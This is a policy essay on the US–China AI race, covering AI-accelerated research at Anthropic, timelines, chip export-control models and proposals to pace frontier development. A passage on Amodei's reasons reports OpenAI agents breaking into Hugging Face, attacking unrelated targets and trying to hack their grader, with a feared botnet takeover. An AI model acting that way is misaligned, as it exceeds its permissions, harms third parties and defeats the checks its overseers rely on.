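The most direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration (recounted in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But AI still needed human help to make major contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can't check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted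 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A faster pace also means that each month of lead represents a larger gap in ability. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, and by 1.4 when it included models from all developers. At those speeds, the four-month lag of the best open-weight models in 2026 represents as much progress as roughly six to eight months did before, which is about the same as the earlier average lag of seven months. The gap in ability may therefore have hardly narrowed, even though the lag in months did.

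The American lead doesn't seem to have widened, as it should have if American laboratories alone were speeding up. Chinese laboratories must have sped up too, perhaps partly by copying, unless American companies are keeping their additional progress private. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include its unreleased models.

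OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI's figures also show that the automation is uneven. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

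Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the same data to argue that METR's tests make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. His comparison implies that agents inside OpenAI complete tasks of about 12 minutes four times out of five, whereas an extrapolation from METR's data puts that length at almost 27 hours. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Naam's finding is compatible with a large speed-up in research, since a researcher who can hand out short tasks all day may get much more done, but it is harder to reconcile with AI soon running a research programme by itself.

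The laboratories expect that to change. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, which is roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. OpenAI is more cautious about dates and whether to go ahead. Its earlier post from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but added that rapid recursive self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". A laboratory that chose not to pursue it would gain less from its lead.

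Davidson's reading of METR's report seems about right. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Research had roughly doubled in speed without hitting a chip shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but one could still appear later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A seven-month lead would then equal 14 to 21 months of progress at the old pace. Whether the lead lasted would depend on how fast Chinese laboratories could automate their own research, which neither METR nor OpenAI measured.

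### AI that helps China make chips

Anthropic argues that advanced AI will speed up semiconductor research and development, and that a lead in AI will therefore widen America's lead in other technologies. But Chinese chipmakers will have such AI too. Chinese AI labs are months behind in models, while Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia in chips. If AI that does engineering work could halve the time Huawei needs to catch up, getting it seven months late would matter little.

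American and Taiwanese companies would also use AI to move faster, so China would catch up only if it gained more from AI than they did. It might, because the leaders have to find new solutions, while SMIC and CXMT are trying to solve problems that other companies have already solved. An AI system can draw on whatever those companies have published.

Software for Chinese chips could benefit first. If coding agents could reliably rewrite programs from Nvidia's CUDA for Huawei's chips, developers would have much less reason to stay with Nvidia. That still looks difficult in late 2026. Agents failed 75 per cent of the time on inference code at OpenAI, which is a bad sign for Chinese developers, whose models are weaker and whose chips are less well documented.

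Chip factories would benefit from AI more slowly. AI can suggest better experiments for improving yield, but a wafer still takes months to pass through an advanced plant, and engineers have to build and test an EUV machine before it can make anything. Even so, AI would probably help most when it was most powerful, so the chip controls could lose value faster during the period when Washington was counting on them.

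### Weapons and cyber operations

A lead could also have lasting effects if one country gained a military advantage before the other could respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a country could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps by tracking every submarine or shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation.

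To get either from a lead of a year or so, the leader would have to turn a better model into a working weapon, make enough of it, and use it or threaten to before the other side found a countermeasure. Anthropic believes a government could field new AI abilities in weeks. That is plausible for hacking tools, which are software. Bauschard pointed out that drones also need minerals, components, factories and trained units. Sensors and missile interceptors have similar requirements. A seven-month software lead could easily end before a factory delivered the first large batch.

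The United States has held a military monopoly of this kind before, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. That was twice as long as the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, by the defence analyst Sam Roggeveen, argues that being first clearly mattered in the Second World War but may have mattered much less in the Cold War. The bomb helped end a war the United States was already fighting. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and Washington was unwilling to start another war to prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States never carried them out.

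A temporary military lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to keep the rival from catching up, and the rival can anticipate this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give someone else a monopoly, through cyberattacks on training runs or, at worst, strikes on data centres. They call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, which might mean limited attacks on American data centres and chip factories. A decisive lead would give Beijing its strongest reason to attack before the United States could use it.

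Cyber defence is a more dependable use for a temporary lead, because a flaw stays fixed once someone fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. Firefox's developers, who had access, fixed more security bugs in the browser that month than in all of 2025. A Chinese model that gains the same ability half a year later will find fewer ways into Firefox. The benefit fades as programmers add new code and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed, and equipment that nobody updates stays vulnerable. But this use requires no attack on anyone, and a lead of four to seven months is long enough to gain much of the benefit.

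### Rules, markets and alliances

Anthropic also hopes that politics and trade would strengthen a US lead. If the United States were far ahead, other countries would have more reason to work with it and buy its AI. A larger group of partners would have more influence over international rules, and the United States would have more leverage to get China to cooperate on AI safety.

These effects would outlast the lead only if the rules were hard to change and customers found it expensive to switch. Rules can last. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had exploded a device before 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, still doesn't qualify. But the treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first American test, and by then China had the bomb and received the same status as the United States. A country that wanted to fix a 12-month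 lead over China in an international agreement would have to negotiate far faster, and China would have little reason to sign. Such an agreement is more likely to affect countries that are further behind.

Customers may also be less loyal to an AI model than to a computing platform. A company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to another, such as a Chinese open-weight model, with modest changes to its software. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, judged that the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally for many practical jobs, such as translating documents or writing routine code. For those jobs, a cheaper Chinese model may outsell a more capable American one.

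Data centres and long supply contracts are harder to replace than models, so they could give the United States a more lasting position. The controls partly undermine this because the licensing rule of November 2026 covers countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, where American and Chinese suppliers could compete. Some buyers who have to wait for a licence will look at Huawei instead. For now Huawei has few chips to spare, which gives American companies some time to establish themselves.

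### A contest without a finish line

Kahl doubts that either country can win outright. An advantage in models doesn't automatically bring one in chips, foreign sales or robotics, so the United States could keep the best models while China did better at building AI into factories and vehicles. He expects an "asymmetric" balance between two AI powers. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, counted at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

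Roggeveen's article quotes a related argument by Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology. Wang expects AI to be powerful but doubts that it will give anyone a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an edge big enough to dominate the world. He argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones and would probably reach superintelligence soon after they did. Unless the advantage took effect immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

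The speed of adoption can easily matter more than a head start of a few months. Suppose American companies get a new kind of model in January 2028 and take three years to reorganise their work around it. Chinese companies get an equally good one seven months later but need only two years. They finish in August 2030, five months before the Americans.

So far, Chinese models have usually followed the leading models within a year, and no single model has given its owner lasting dominance. But in those years people did most of the research and companies sold access to many of their best models, both of which helped followers keep up. If AI takes over the research and laboratories keep the results private, copying will become harder. Gradual progress can also produce a large gap without crossing any special threshold. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a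 model 12 months behind can complete tasks only about a tenth as long as the leader can.

Bauschard proposes judging a lead by what it lets one country do to another. An advantage matters if it works outside benchmarks, if the country can deploy it on a large scale, and if the other side can't counter it before the next model appears. Fixing software flaws early passes most of this test, but a higher score on a general index of AI ability doesn't pass it, however large the lead.

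Anthropic accepts part of the gradualists' case. Its 2028 paper warns that talk of a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" on four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, but grants that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

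There could still be a window despite this concession, since secure software and long supply contracts can outlast a lead without ending the contest. But the concession weakens the case for accepting almost any drawback to be ahead in 2028. Washington could ignore the controls' later effects on Chinese chipmaking only if the contest ended that year. Otherwise, a stronger Huawei in the 2030s counts against the controls, and what the United States gains in 2028 has to outweigh it. Anthropic largely avoids this trade-off by arguing that China's chip industry is unlikely to challenge American and allied leadership.

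## When the AI transition would have to come for the controls to pay off

Cutting off chip sales to China widens the American lead in AI only after Chinese laboratories run short of chips and train weaker models as a result. Years later, once Chinese factories can replace the missing chips, the control again adds little to that lead or even leaves China ahead. A control therefore helps with the AI transition only if the transition starts after the control takes effect and before it wears off. If Washington adopts a control in 2027 that takes two years to work and wears off after ten, it helps if the transition starts between 2029 and 2037.

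### How long the controls take to work

The researcher Erich Grunewald estimates that a Chinese laboratory needs six to 12 months to buy and install new chips, then six to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The total is one to two and a half years, which he rounds to one or two. A shortage affects the running of finished models sooner, because that work can start as soon as the chips are installed.

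Equipment controls take about five years to affect AI models. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and Grunewald thinks the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023. A factory's lower output then takes another year or two to affect the models. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably fall in between.

On these estimates, new limits on chip sales adopted in December 2026 would start to weaken Chinese models between late 2027 and late 2028. New limits on equipment would do so around the end of 2031.

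Some controls work faster because they take away something already in use. A laboratory that loses a rented cluster can run fewer experiments the next day. The November 2026 rule on remote access could therefore matter in 2027. A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would probably also have an effect sooner than a ban on selling them.

The lags don't weaken the case for controls that have been in force for years. The EUV ban and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 already limit Chinese laboratories, so they would help even if the window opened in 2027. Lifting them would usually take a year or more to help China, although Chinese companies could install the H200s already in Hong Kong within months if both governments allowed it.

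### A dispute about whether any date fits

In an online exchange in 2025, the AI policy researcher David Manheim argued that there is hardly any date for the AI transition at which the controls would pay off. If AI takes off before about 2028, he wrote, it is too late for policies on chip factories and power plants to change who has the chips. If AI instead adds a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, models will spread around the world before the extra growth gives any country a decisive advantage. The countries that use AI the most will then gain the most, wherever the chips come from.

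Manheim was mainly criticising efforts to move chipmaking to the United States, but he thought export restrictions had a similar weakness. Companies that can profit from chips will pay smugglers or rent computing power abroad, so a ban works much like a tax. He also argued that cheap Chinese electricity could make up for less efficient chips, at least for inference.

Even free electricity would save a Chinese company only a small part of the cost of buying and running AI chips. A chip that draws one kilowatt uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours in four years, which costs $2,800 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. One of Huawei's 950DT chips costs about $37,000.

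Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, replied that Manheim had left out the years in between. He thought China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so the controls could make a large difference from 2025 to 2035 and might leave the United States with a lasting advantage. The controls don't have to stop every chip, because the country with more compute can run more AI agents even if both countries' models are equally good. Wildeford compared the controls to the sanctions on Russian oil, which leak but still force Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price.

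By Grunewald's estimates of the lags, even equipment controls adopted in 2025 could affect Chinese AI by about 2030. He expected the effects to last well into the 2030s and perhaps the 2040s. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE had spent 23 years on lithography without producing an immersion DUV machine, the kind SMIC buys from ASML, and EUV machines are far harder to make. China was also spending less than its rivals combined. The industry association SEMI expected it to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together.

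Manheim conceded that near and distant dates are two ends of a range. He also accepted Grunewald's lags and agreed that renting chips is a poorer substitute for owning them than he had assumed. In a note added to his original argument, he said that export controls probably would matter.

He still doubted that policies on where companies make chips would matter in time. Someone who expects the transition in 2029 or 2030 can't count on equipment controls that only begin to work in 2030. He still expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production after 2035. He also thought that if the transition was near, governments most needed to cooperate on keeping AI under control, and that fights over chips could do more harm than good.

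Manheim is right that new equipment controls would come too late for a transition in 2029, but the EUV ban will have been holding SMIC back for years by then. What happens after 2035 is much harder to judge. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia extends only to 2030.

### Adding up the possible dates

Manheim ended by asking for more explicit models of how chip policy depends on the date. A simple one takes every year in which the window might open and multiplies its probability by the number of months the control would add to the lead in that year:

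expected added lead = sum over all dates of (probability that the window opens then × months the control adds then)

Suppose the window can open only in 2028, 2032 or 2040. The table shows how many months two controls would add to the American lead in each case. All the numbers are invented.

| | Window in 2028 | Window in 2032 | Window in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 12 | 6 | −3 |
| Equipment controls | 2 | 10 | 6 |

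The −3 means that by 2040 the chip controls have helped China on balance, by speeding up its own production.

Someone who expects an early transition might give the three dates probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Chip controls would then add an expected 0.7 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 − 0.1 × 3, or 9.3 months, to the lead, compared with 4.0 months from equipment controls. Someone who expects a late transition might give probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, in which case equipment controls would add 6.8 months and chip controls 1.2. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore prefer different policies because they expect the transition at different times.

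In this example, chip controls always win if the chance of a window in 2028 is above 47 per cent, and always lose if it is below 29 per cent. Between those figures, the result depends on how likely 2032 is compared with 2040.

Washington can also use both controls at once, and together they may add more to the lead than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose China gets ten units of compute a year from abroad and ten from its own factories. Chip controls that stop all imports cut its supply from 20 units to ten. Equipment controls that halve domestic production cut it to 15. Together they cut it to five. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, chip controls alone add six months to the lead and equipment controls alone add 2.5, but the two together add 12, because equipment controls have a larger effect when China depends entirely on its own factories.

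To replace the invented months with real estimates, one needs a model of how China catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a compact one, in which the follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. It reaches the leader's present level after this time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here *G* is the gap in progress between the two, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that closes each month as methods spread. Chip controls lower *a*, while better security at American laboratories lowers δ. If *G* is 7, *a* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the follower needs 8.8 months to close the gap. Cutting *a* by a fifth adds 1.4 months, and cutting δ by a fifth adds 0.6. If the gap were twice as large, the same cut in *a* would add 1.7 months, so the value of a chip control also depends on how far behind China is when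 the window opens.

### If no window opens, or policy changes on the way

The probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the window may never open. If there is a 20 per cent chance of that and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, every expected lead in the example falls by a fifth. With early dates, the expected lead from chip controls falls from 9.3 months to 7.4, and the lead from equipment controls falls from 4.0 to 3.2. The ranking stays the same, but the case for any controls gets weaker, because the United States bears their costs whether or not a window opens. If those costs were equivalent to losing 3.5 months of lead, equipment controls would be worthwhile at 4.0 months but not at 3.2.

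A month of lead may also be worth more at some dates than at others, for instance when AI is progressing faster. The model can include this by weighting the months at each date. With the later set of probabilities, chip controls overtake equipment controls only if a month in 2028 is worth more than 6.6 times a month at the other dates. An early month could also be worth less, for instance if the government had no plan for using the lead. With the earlier set of probabilities, equipment controls come out ahead if a month in 2028 is worth less than about a quarter of a later one.

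The sum treats a 10 per cent chance of gaining 12 months as equal to a certain gain of 1.2 months. That would be wrong if a lead had to reach some minimum length to be useful to the United States, because a certain 1.2 months might then be useless, while the chance of 12 months could still be worth a great deal.

Washington doesn't have to settle its policy for 2040 now. It could lift the chip controls after 2032 if no window has opened. Under the later set of probabilities, this would raise the controls' expected value from 1.2 months to 3.0 if it avoided the whole loss in 2040. But Chinese factories would keep the experience they had gained, so lifting the controls might avoid only half of the loss, and the expected value would then be 2.1 months.

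Starting early matters more for equipment controls. A government that waited until 2030 to see how AI developed would have no working equipment controls until about 2035. It would miss the windows in 2028 and 2032 and lose 3.2 of the expected 6.8 months.

ICLE recommended making the controls flexible enough to adapt as the technology changes. That works only if the evidence arrives early enough, and AI forecasts can change very quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. If Washington had tightened chip sales in response, the effect on Chinese models would have begun between spring 2027 and spring 2028, leaving little time before the new date.

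### What current forecasts imply

Some forecasters now expect the transition very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that AI good enough to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

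Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up at less than 4 per cent. Their new calculations put the arrival of automated research between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method.

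If the window opens in 2027, new limits on chip sales will mostly come too late, though people often treat such early dates as a reason to tighten the controls at once. The older controls and the restrictions on rented compute would still help. Lifland and colleagues also warned that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft could cancel much of the lead the controls had provided.

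Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that forecasters had reacted too strongly. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its findings are weak evidence of how soon the resulting systems would master other kinds of work. Progress in those other kinds of work could depend on data that is slow to collect.

He also doubted that AI had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 per cent of their colleagues to avoid going back to an older model. That implies they were only about 1.3 times as fast.

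Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments. If that explains much of the acceleration, the window may be further away than Lifland and colleagues think, and chips matter more for reaching it. Both would strengthen the case for chip controls, because new controls would have time to take effect and a country without enough chips would fall further behind.

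Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argued that a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. By that standard, new limits on chip sales alone are a poor policy, because they do little if those events happen in 2027 and may do harm by 2040.

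Other forecasts spread the probability over more years, so they fit the invented example better. In this comparison, 2028 stands for any date before 2030, 2032 for dates from 2030 to 2034, and 2040 for anything later. Brendan Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives a 60 per cent chance of fully automated programming by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI is November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The table interpolates linearly between these dates.

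| Forecast | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2034 | Later | Chip controls | Equipment controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead | 60% | 20% | 20% | 7.8 months | 4.4 months |
| Metaculus | 42% | 26% | 32% | 5.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Metaculus, ignoring windows before late March 2028 | 17% | 26% | 32% | 2.6 months | 4.9 months |

The last row is the most relevant to new restrictions, because controls adopted in December 2026 would do little about a window that opened before late March 2028. Excluding those early windows turns a near tie into a clear advantage for equipment controls. The months are still invented, so the result illustrates how much the lag matters and isn't an estimate of what either policy would achieve.

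The Metaculus forecasts also fit together badly. Users expect a weaker form of general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, around January 2030, which is ten months before their median date for general AI. Different people answered the different questions, and medians don't have to add up, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact dates.

Academic and industry experts expect a much later transition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 on when most members of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, AI would have to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median year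 was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had a median of 2047.

The experts' combined answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Even if every one of those windows opened at the best possible time for chip controls, they would add only 2.4 months (0.2 × 12) to the expected lead. For equipment controls, the same calculation gives 2.0 months, plus whatever they add after 2039.

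Recent experience suggests that these dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

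Progress on such tests doesn't show how soon AI will do most office work, so the experts could still be roughly right about AGI as the survey defined it. There is stronger evidence that AI research will be automated early. Someone who thinks the window opens with automated research should therefore give much more weight to the next few years than someone who thinks it opens when AI transforms the whole economy.

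The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development substantially on purpose. If the leading companies did slow down, the AI transition would come later, and controls that are too late for a transition in 2027 might have time to take effect.

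## What the bought time can be used for

The value of delaying Chinese AI depends only on what American companies and the American government do with the time. If the controls add six months to the lead and everyone carries on as before, companies will build the same AI systems with the same faults, and China will get them six months later. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as one of three factors in building advanced AI safely, along with progress in safety research and the evaluation of risks, and restraint alone does not improve the other two.

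A lead has three main uses. American laboratories can extend it by using every available chip to build better models. They can also use it to develop AI more slowly while they make their models safer and harder to steal. Or Washington can seek negotiated limits on both countries while the American position is strong. These uses conflict, because a month spent on safety usually shortens the lead, and once the lead is gone it no longer helps Washington negotiate.

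Many supporters of the controls have wanted to extend the lead. In January 2025 Amodei defended them as a way of keeping democracies at the forefront of AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of American policy to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Someone who believes that has little reason to slow down. According to *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in the summer of 2026 that delaying American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk.

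### Amodei's case for slowing down

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to use some of the lead. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

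Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little economic damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

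Researchers can now study such behaviour directly. Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it for alignment. He proposed what he called pacing, in which developers would keep training frontier AI but deliberately advance it more slowly than they could, so that safety work can keep up.

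His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Until the third step succeeds, how far Amodei would slow down depends on China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies had avoided, and that if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily.

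For this reason Amodei combined the slowdown with demands for tighter controls, asking Washington to withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He had wanted the controls to keep the United States ahead in 2025, and now he also wanted them to let the country slow down without falling behind.

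Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November. The outline requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and it includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader duty to pace. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wanted to maintain export controls while the US talked to China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

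### How much time a lead buys

Suppose that American laboratories are *L* months ahead and slow down to a fraction *s* of Chinese speed. Chinese laboratories then gain 1 − *s* months on them every month, so the lead lasts:

time until China catches up = L / (1 − s)

If American laboratories work at half speed, a nine-month lead lasts 18 months. Nine months is the top of the range Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In those 18 months, the laboratories make the progress they would have made in nine months at full speed, so slowing down gives them nine extra months.

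If both countries would otherwise move at the same speed, the extra time always equals the lead of *L* months, whether the leader slows down a little for years or a lot for a short while. To get an extra year or two from the lead alone, the United States would need to be 12 to 24 months ahead, but most measurements from 2026 put it three to eight months ahead. By Rhodium Group's figures, strict enforcement of the controls would add five or six months in 2027, which would bring the total to between eight and 14 months.

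The extra time grows if Chinese laboratories slow down too. The table is based on a nine-month lead, with American laboratories moving at half speed.

| Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 9 months |
| 84% | 27 months | 13 months |
| 75% | 36 months | 18 months |
| 50% | No limit | No limit |

The arithmetic is the same whether Chinese laboratories slow down by agreement or because they lack chips. Assuming research speed rises with the square root of compute, the 84 per cent row shows roughly what would happen if they lost all their overseas compute, about 30 per cent of their total. On those assumptions, the November 2026 rule on rented chips could add about four months for safety work, provided that Chinese firms found no replacement.

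In every row but the last, the slowdown ends with the two countries level. A government that wanted to keep some of its lead, for negotiations or in case it had misjudged China, would have to speed up again earlier and gain less.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack argued in October 2026 that the United States has room for pacing because its more important lead is in compute. China would need years to close the American compute advantage of about nine to one, while the American lead in research is only a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory can do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. If so, it could slow down to the Chinese laboratory's speed without losing any of its lead, and use the freed chips for safety, security and customers. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run enough copies of its own models to put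 several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

He also doubted that sprinting is as fast as it looks. Forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A laboratory that loses two months a year to such failures makes the same progress as one that works without interruption at 83 per cent of the speed.

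*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for slowing down. Auditors would verify how each company divides its compute, and companies would then move chips out of capabilities research. In their example, this research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while customers' share rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) by a year.

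Suppose that an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese rival accepts the 15 per cent cap, while the rival keeps using 64 per cent for such research. The American laboratory would have 82 per cent as much research compute, and by the square-root rule it would work at 91 per cent of the rival's speed. A nine-month lead would last almost eight years. No forecast about AI is reliable over so long a period, but the result shows why Parrack finds pacing affordable. It also shows how much his case depends on China's compute:

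| China's position | American speed relative to China's | How long a nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91% | Almost 8 years |
| The Chinese laboratory's compute doubles | 64% | 18 months |
| Three such Chinese laboratories pool their compute | 52% | 11 months |

Parrack considers both the danger that China might pool its compute when American companies can't and the danger that export controls might fail while the United States is moving slowly. Policy could double China's compute. Rhodium Group projects that in 2030 China would have 1.7 to 3.4 times as much compute under the looser policy as under strict enforcement. A slower American laboratory depends more on the controls than a faster one, because it can rely less on its own speed to stay ahead.

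The United States could respond by lifting its own cap. New chips usually take one to two and a half years to produce better models, so Washington would have some warning if it noticed the shipments. It might get almost no warning if Chinese companies rented the chips abroad, or if Beijing ordered its laboratories to pool their existing chips.

Parrack also warns that the United States could lose its lead by accident. If the government believed it had a nine-month lead when it really had four months, and slowed to half speed, it would expect the lead to last 18 months but lose it after eight. Such a mistake is hard to avoid because the available measurements of the lead differ by a factor of more than two and leave out models that Chinese companies keep private.

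Safety work can also use compute that would otherwise serve customers, which need not delay capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take chips from customers or from capability research. When customers supplied most of the extra safety compute early on, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 51 per cent in a pessimistic version of the model, and from 25 to 14 per cent in an optimistic one. Cutting capability research as well lowered the probability by no more than one further percentage point.

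In both versions, moving compute from customers to safety roughly halves the cumulative hazard without using up any of the lead over China. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, and nobody has been able to measure its effectiveness. Moving the compute also weakens an American advantage that Parrack counts on, because serving fewer customers means running fewer AI workers.

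### American laboratories and their own race

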